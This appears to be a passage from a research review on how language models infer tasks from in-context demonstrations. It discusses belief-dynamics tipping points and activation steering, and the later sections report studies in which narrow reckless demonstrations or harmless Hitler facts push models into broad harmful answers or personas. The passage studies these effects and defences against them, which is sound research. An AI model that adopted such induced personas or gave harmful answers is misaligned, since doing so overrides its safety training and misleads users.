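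In prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every unambiguous one, the relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when the demonstrations could also attend to one another. In ordinary prompts, later demonstrations received more attention, which may be one reason order matters. With ten demonstrations, interaction between them partly reduced this imbalance.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connect hidden states to the mixture formula itself. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where each task was a different bias. After $n$ observations, the hidden state was approximately

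$$h_n \approx \mu_n + \sum_k \beta_{n,k}\,\theta_k + \nu,$$

where $\mu_n$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ the vector for task $k$, and $\nu$ a term for the current token. The weights $\beta_{n,k}$ add up to 1 and approximate the task posterior. If a model represented sentiment and genre in this way, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the task part of its state would lie on the line between the two vectors, seven tenths of the way towards sentiment.

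For tasks outside the training set, the networks used a different group of directions, almost perpendicular to the task vectors. These directions appeared only when training had covered enough different tasks. This resembles the difference between recognising a task and learning one. Yan and colleagues also found that the description failed when the hidden task was a long string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, because the hidden states did not settle into a stable vector for each string.

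Large language models may not keep a running estimate of the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that models remain sensitive to the task throughout a prompt but only form a representation that transfers to other prompts when one is needed. Its method examines one token and one layer at a time, so it could miss a representation spread over several. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how models complete abstract three-token patterns and concludes that demonstrations strengthen a mechanism the model already has. Gemma 2 2B needed up to ten demonstrations to match larger models.

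### Is the inferred task more than a description?

Even if a model passes all the behavioural tests, "inferred task" may be only a convenient label. Some rule will fit any set of answers reasonably well, so a good fit does not show that the network contains anything corresponding to that rule. A model could appear to sort by sentiment while only combining copying, similarity to earlier examples and a preference for recent labels.

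A model may hold information that it doesn't use, so finding the task in its hidden states is not enough to tell whether demonstrations changed the task or only the output. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studies prompts that describe a small invented world and then set a task about it. Demonstrations from other worlds moved the model's representation of the described world into different directions, which affected how later parts of the network read it, and performance improved.

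Interventions are better evidence of a changed task. Inserting a task vector made models perform a task on queries that were not used to create the vector, sometimes even when the demonstrations in the prompt showed a different task. Function vectors also worked in new formats, where there were no earlier labels to copy. For simple tasks with one-word answers, these results are hard to explain without some internal state that plays the role of a task.

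Inserting such a state shows only that it is sufficient, and the model might normally reach its answers by another route. Removing the relevant heads tests whether it does. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which in-context learning collapsed when researchers erased the outputs of the function-vector heads. In Liu's experiment, however, four heads in Pythia-1B could restore most of the probability of "dog", but disabling the heads that seemed to promote "cat" did not remove the effect. Other parts of the network must have been able to produce it.

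The case is weaker for tasks like the editor's. Most of these experiments used rules that fit in a phrase, such as "give the capital", and researchers chose in advance which tasks to look for. A magazine's own scheme for mixed reviews may involve many borderline judgements, and no single vector may represent it. The inferred task would then be a summary of processing spread over many heads and positions. The editor could still test it with disagreement queries, because they require only the model's answers.

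## How narrow demonstrations can change behaviour broadly and suddenly

Suppose all the demonstrations in a prompt are film reviews labelled by one unusually harsh critic, who marks a review negative unless it is a rave. From these, a model may learn how to label film reviews, but it may also infer that a harsh critic is doing the labelling. That inference would also affect its answers about restaurants and novels, even though no demonstration mentioned them. The inferred task can be much wider than the demonstrated one because a set of answers is evidence about who is answering and what kind of text this is.

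In an invented example, a prompt contains three reckless answers to questions about money. They might come from an adviser who is usually careful (prior 99%), reckless about everything (0.8%), or reckless only about money (0.2%). Advisers give reckless answers 90% of the time on subjects they are reckless about and 3% of the time on others, so each demonstration multiplies the odds that the adviser is reckless about money by 30. After all three, a careful adviser is almost ruled out. The probability of a reckless answer to a question about health has risen from 4% to 72%, because the adviser is now most likely reckless about everything.

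More demonstrations about money would hardly change that 72%, because they fit both reckless advisers. One sensible answer about health from the same adviser would help far more, cutting the weight on general recklessness from 80% to 29%.

### Prior, evidence and a tipping point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a formula for behaviour in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They consider a target concept $c$, such as a particular personality, and its opposite $c'$. After $N$ demonstrations that all fit $c$,

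$$\log\frac{P(c\mid \text{prompt})}{P(c'\mid \text{prompt})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, which is negative for a concept the model initially disfavours. The second term is the evidence from the demonstrations, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Converting these log odds to a probability gives the model's probability of answering in line with $c$.

If the demonstrations were independent evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to $N$. Bigelow and colleagues instead assume that the $n$th demonstration adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the total grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the hundredth demonstration adds a tenth as much as the first. Bayes' rule alone doesn't require this assumption; they took it from earlier measurements of how predictions improve with longer prompts. The assumption would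 make sense for a model trained on ordinary documents, whose lines are seldom independent.

A coin-flipping experiment supports the idea that models discount long records. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many new flips it took to offset old ones. When Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next flip, a record of 64 flips counted as only about 17, and records longer than 32 flips counted for hardly more than a record of 32.

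The log odds rise smoothly, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero, climbs quickly around even odds and then levels off. The tipping point, where the two concepts are equally probable, comes at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $b=-8$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which are again invented values. The prior odds are then about 1 to 3,000, and the tipping point is $(8/2)^2 = 16$ demonstrations. The other two rows of the table show the effect of raising or lowering the log odds by 2 throughout.

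| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target behaviour | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Log odds raised by 2 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Log odds lowered by 2 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

In the first row, nine demonstrations supply three quarters of the evidence needed to reach even odds, yet the model still behaves as before about seven times in eight. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in the posterior. Someone who reads only the model's answers would get little warning. The probabilities give more warning, since the target behaviour is already more than fifty times as likely after four demonstrations as it was at the start.

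### Activation steering as a change of prior

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues computed the vector by averaging the hidden states at the end of texts that showed the target behaviour and subtracting the average for texts that showed the opposite. They then added $m$ times this vector at one layer. Task vectors and function vectors work in a similar way, but Bigelow and colleagues also kept the demonstrations in the prompt, so the effects of the demonstrations and the vector can be compared.

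The argument for treating this as a change of prior rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in their hidden states. If a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state gives the log odds of a concept, then moving the state along the concept's direction adds a fixed amount to those log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The full model is

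$$\log\frac{P(c\mid \text{prompt})}{P(c'\mid \text{prompt})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the vector acts. Steering slides the S-shaped curve towards fewer or more demonstrations, as in the lower rows of the table. A small amount of steering makes little difference far from the tipping point and a large one close to it.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified language model, in which steering multiplies each word's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the steering strength. This is a linear shift in log odds. But the factor depends only on the word, so steering in that model is indistinguishable from an output bias. Bigelow and colleagues could distinguish the two because they used yes-or-no questions, half of which called for "Yes" from someone with the target personality and half for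 "No". Steering moved the tipping point, which a bias towards "Yes" could not have done because it would help on one half of the questions and hurt on the other.

Whether the Bayesian description fits also depends on how long the steering lasts. A Bayesian predictor's prior remains a fixed term in the log odds however much evidence arrives later. Li and colleagues found that a steering vector behaves like this only if it is added at every position. When they added it just once, at the end of a record of coin flips, sixteen new flips removed most of its effect in two models. At most 12% of the change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3 8B, whereas about 42% of the difference produced by real flips remained. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the effect, so the new evidence must have done so. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change lasted at least as well as one from real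 flips. That model is larger and newer and has a different architecture, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

### Tests on personas and reversed labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personality sets of 1,000 questions each. Three covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of nihilism. Each question asked whether the model would say a particular statement. They put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the prompt, all consistent with the target personality, and varied the steering strength. They averaged results over 100 random prompts for each combination of question count and steering strength. They did most of the work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran further tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

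They fitted the four parameters on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personalities in Llama 3.1 8B. It was the same for the 70-billion-weight model, but that model adopted the personalities after only a few demonstrations. In another test, the prompts paired financial sentences with permuted sentiment labels, so the model had to learn new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more demonstrations than for the personalities. This fits other experiments in which models learned reversed labels slowly.

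These correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because the probabilities ran from near zero to near one and any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fitting. The predicted tipping points are a stricter test, and there the correlation was still 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. However, the researchers chose behaviours that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 demonstrations, so the tests don't show how well the formula predicts behaviours that level off earlier. For personality traits that models already favour, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

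Averaging across prompts can also hide abrupt changes. If one random prompt switches the model's behaviour abruptly at 10 demonstrations and another does so at 25, their average rises more gradually. The fitted curve describes a typical prompt, so a user with one particular prompt could see a sharper change at a different point.

The linear shift in log odds is a good approximation only over a limited range of steering strengths. Above that range, behaviour drifted towards chance instead of towards the target, even in long prompts. Adding the steering vector usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in a small model called Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect at any layer.

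### The prior that post-training leaves behind

The scaling law from Arora and colleagues also adds evidence to a prior, but it doesn't discount later demonstrations, so the log odds grow linearly. In the numerical example above, log odds that start at −8 and rise by 2 nats per demonstration would reach zero after four demonstrations instead of sixteen. Their law also allows correct answers to have a probability below 1 under their own task, so a curve can level off at, say, 70%, whereas the belief-dynamics formula always approaches 100%.

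The data don't clearly favour any of these shapes, as with synthetic text. When Arora and colleagues fitted their law to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, its average normalised error was 0.163, while three formulas with no Bayesian derivation had errors between 0.160 and 0.168.

The fitted parameters are more useful than the shape because they separate a behaviour's initial probability, or prior, from how well the model can carry it out. Arora and colleagues used them to study what post-training changes. They took small networks trained on the five concepts of GINC and fine-tuned them on one. A little fine-tuning moved the prior sharply towards that concept but left the networks' knowledge of the other four mostly intact. The larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors moved. Training that rewarded the favoured concept over the others altered the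 networks' knowledge more, but also damaged their knowledge of the favoured concept.

They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour, but the posterior still approached its maximum when the prompt held enough examples of that behaviour. The belief-dynamics formula shows why a lower prior gives limited protection. If safety training cut the prior odds in the example from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 9 million, the log odds would fall from −8 to −16, but the tipping point would rise from 16 demonstrations to only 64. If evidence grew linearly with the number of demonstrations, the tipping point would only double. A stronger defence would have to include training that lowers $\gamma$, making the behaviour harder to learn from a prompt.

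### Bad answers that spread to other subjects

The first clear case of narrow examples changing behaviour broadly came from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any change to the weights.

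Their prompts both showed the model harmful text and presented it as a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They drew ten sets of eight reckless answers about investing and ten about extreme sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given each set either as demonstrations or, with the answers unchanged, as excerpts from documents it could consult. It then answered 64 other questions. A second model judged whether each answer was both coherent and misaligned, where "misaligned" meant clearly harmful or contrary to what a responsible assistant should say.

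With demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned after the investing examples and 32.3% after the sports examples, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% with documents. All twenty sets showed the difference. People who labelled a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from found nearly the same rates, so the judge did not cause the gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, health or crime. On the remaining 35 questions, 28.6% and 31.4% of the answers after demonstrations were still misaligned.

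Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, such as their question-and-answer layout and the empty slot at the end for the next answer. To find out which features mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of investing answers in a range of forms:

| How the answers appeared in the prompt | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
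| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers from third-party cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |

The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. The content of the excerpts also mattered. With the same request to continue, 54.3% of answers were misaligned when the excerpts were reckless, but none were when Liu and colleagues replaced them with sensible excerpts of the same length.

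The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave 10.9% misaligned answers after investing demonstrations and none after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect with demonstrations of false beliefs and almost no effect with investing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each gave only 32 answers per condition, so the results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates describe a particular generation of models.

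Quoted material becomes much safer if the prompt tells the model not to trust it. In four tests, 40% to 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Liu and colleagues then added a system message, a high-priority instruction from whoever runs the model, that told Gemini to treat the quoted block as untrusted evidence. With this message, none of the 105 answers in each test was misaligned. The researchers did not test the message against someone actively trying to defeat it.

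### Persona, conflict or continuation

There are three competing explanations for these results. The first is that the model infers a persona, meaning a character who would give such answers, and then speaks as that character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes the general version of this idea, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In Bayesian terms, post-training would give the Assistant a large prior, but demonstrations could still outweigh it.

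Afonin and colleagues prefer a conflict between following the context and following safety training. In support of this, they found that instructions to prioritise the context increased the effect. A third possibility is surface continuation, in which the model carries on the tone and form of the text without inferring anything about a speaker. The three make different predictions:

| Test | Inferred persona | Conflict with safety training | Surface continuation |
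|---|---|---|---|
| Present the same bad answers as someone else's | Little effect | Little effect, if the model need not follow them | Similar effect, as the words are the same |
| Give harmless facts that suggest a bad character | Broad change | No change, as nothing harmful is there to follow | Similar form, but no change in values |
| Add more bad examples | Rise, then a plateau | Rise or fall, depending on which side gains | Rise |

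Liu and colleagues found that identical words had almost no effect when labelled as bad examples or third-party cases, which counts heavily against simple copying. Their results are also hard to explain with the persona account. A log of the assistant's own reckless answers should be strong evidence about its character, yet it produced only 3.9% misaligned answers until the prompt asked for more of the same. In real multi-turn conversations without such a request, the rate was between 0% and 4.8%. So the model has to treat the earlier behaviour as a guide to what it should do next, and inferring a character from that behaviour does not guarantee that it will.

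The two susceptible models also differed in how much the source of the text mattered. Liu and colleagues put the reckless answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, then asked the model to continue them. Gemini followed both at similar rates, 45% to 52%. Grok followed its own earlier turns 35.2% of the time for investing and 19.0% for sports, but tool output less than 2% of the time. This difference in Grok was only suggestive after correction for multiple tests. A model inferring its own persona should behave like Grok, since tool output is little evidence about the assistant. Gemini seems to have followed the request to continue regardless of where the text appeared.

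The best evidence that a model infers a persona from demonstrations comes from harmless facts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B innocuous biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers. After about ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed the S-shaped curve of the belief-dynamics model, with the tipping point at about six facts. Because the answers contained no harmful advice to copy and none conflicted with safety training on its own, the shift must have come from what the facts implied together.

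Results from longer prompts favour the conflict account, at least for Gemini. With two to eight investing demonstrations, about 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned. This fell to 27.4% with 16 demonstrations and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. If more demonstrations only added evidence for a persona, misalignment should not have fallen. A long run of reckless answers might instead make the problem easier for the model to detect, so that its safety training has more effect. However, Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples at each length, so the later examples may just have been less effective.

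#### Evidence from inside networks

The evidence from fine-tuned models is divided. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly and predicted whether a model would show it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. In their fine-tuned models, misalignment weakened as questions became less similar to the training examples, as measured in the original model's representations. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across twelve settings. Rewriting the training content in a different format roughly halved the effect.

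Li, Dai and colleagues found no such decline with distance in models they had simply prompted to adopt an evil persona. The demonstrations in the Gemini experiments look more like a persona prompt than like fine-tuning in this respect, because their effect was almost as strong on unrelated subjects as on the full set of questions. The comparison is rough, since the Gemini experiments sorted questions by topic, while Li, Dai and colleagues measured distance inside the network. Still, it suggests that evidence against personas in fine-tuned models may not apply to prompts.

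Liu and colleagues looked for a corresponding direction in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. They found one that distinguished harmful text framed for continuation from the other conditions, but steering along it did not reliably change the rate of misaligned answers. The direction may therefore accompany the behaviour without causing it.

A simpler task makes it easier to test whether a model infers a hidden structure or copies local patterns. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, arranged words on a grid or a ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences from random walks between neighbouring words. When a prompt mixed the two layouts equally, the model's hidden states represented each layout separately, which is hard to explain if the model had only blended the transitions it had seen. Replacing the final hidden state with one from a prompt that used the other layout almost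 completely transferred the preference for that layout.

They conclude that inference and copying operate together. Their fitted curves are weaker evidence for inference. The complexity penalty they added to the belief-dynamics model was positive, but with only two layouts this only means that the grid had the lower prior. The transferred hidden state also came from a long prompt in which the model had probably seen the relevant transitions, so copying could have produced some of its content.

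Even a persona that a model has clearly adopted may be superficial. Berczi and colleagues report early experiments in which personas from prompts usually looked like role-play, while fine-tuned ones seemed more fully part of the model. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without them starts from the original prior. To remove a fine-tuned persona, developers have to train the model again, although Wang et al. found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough.
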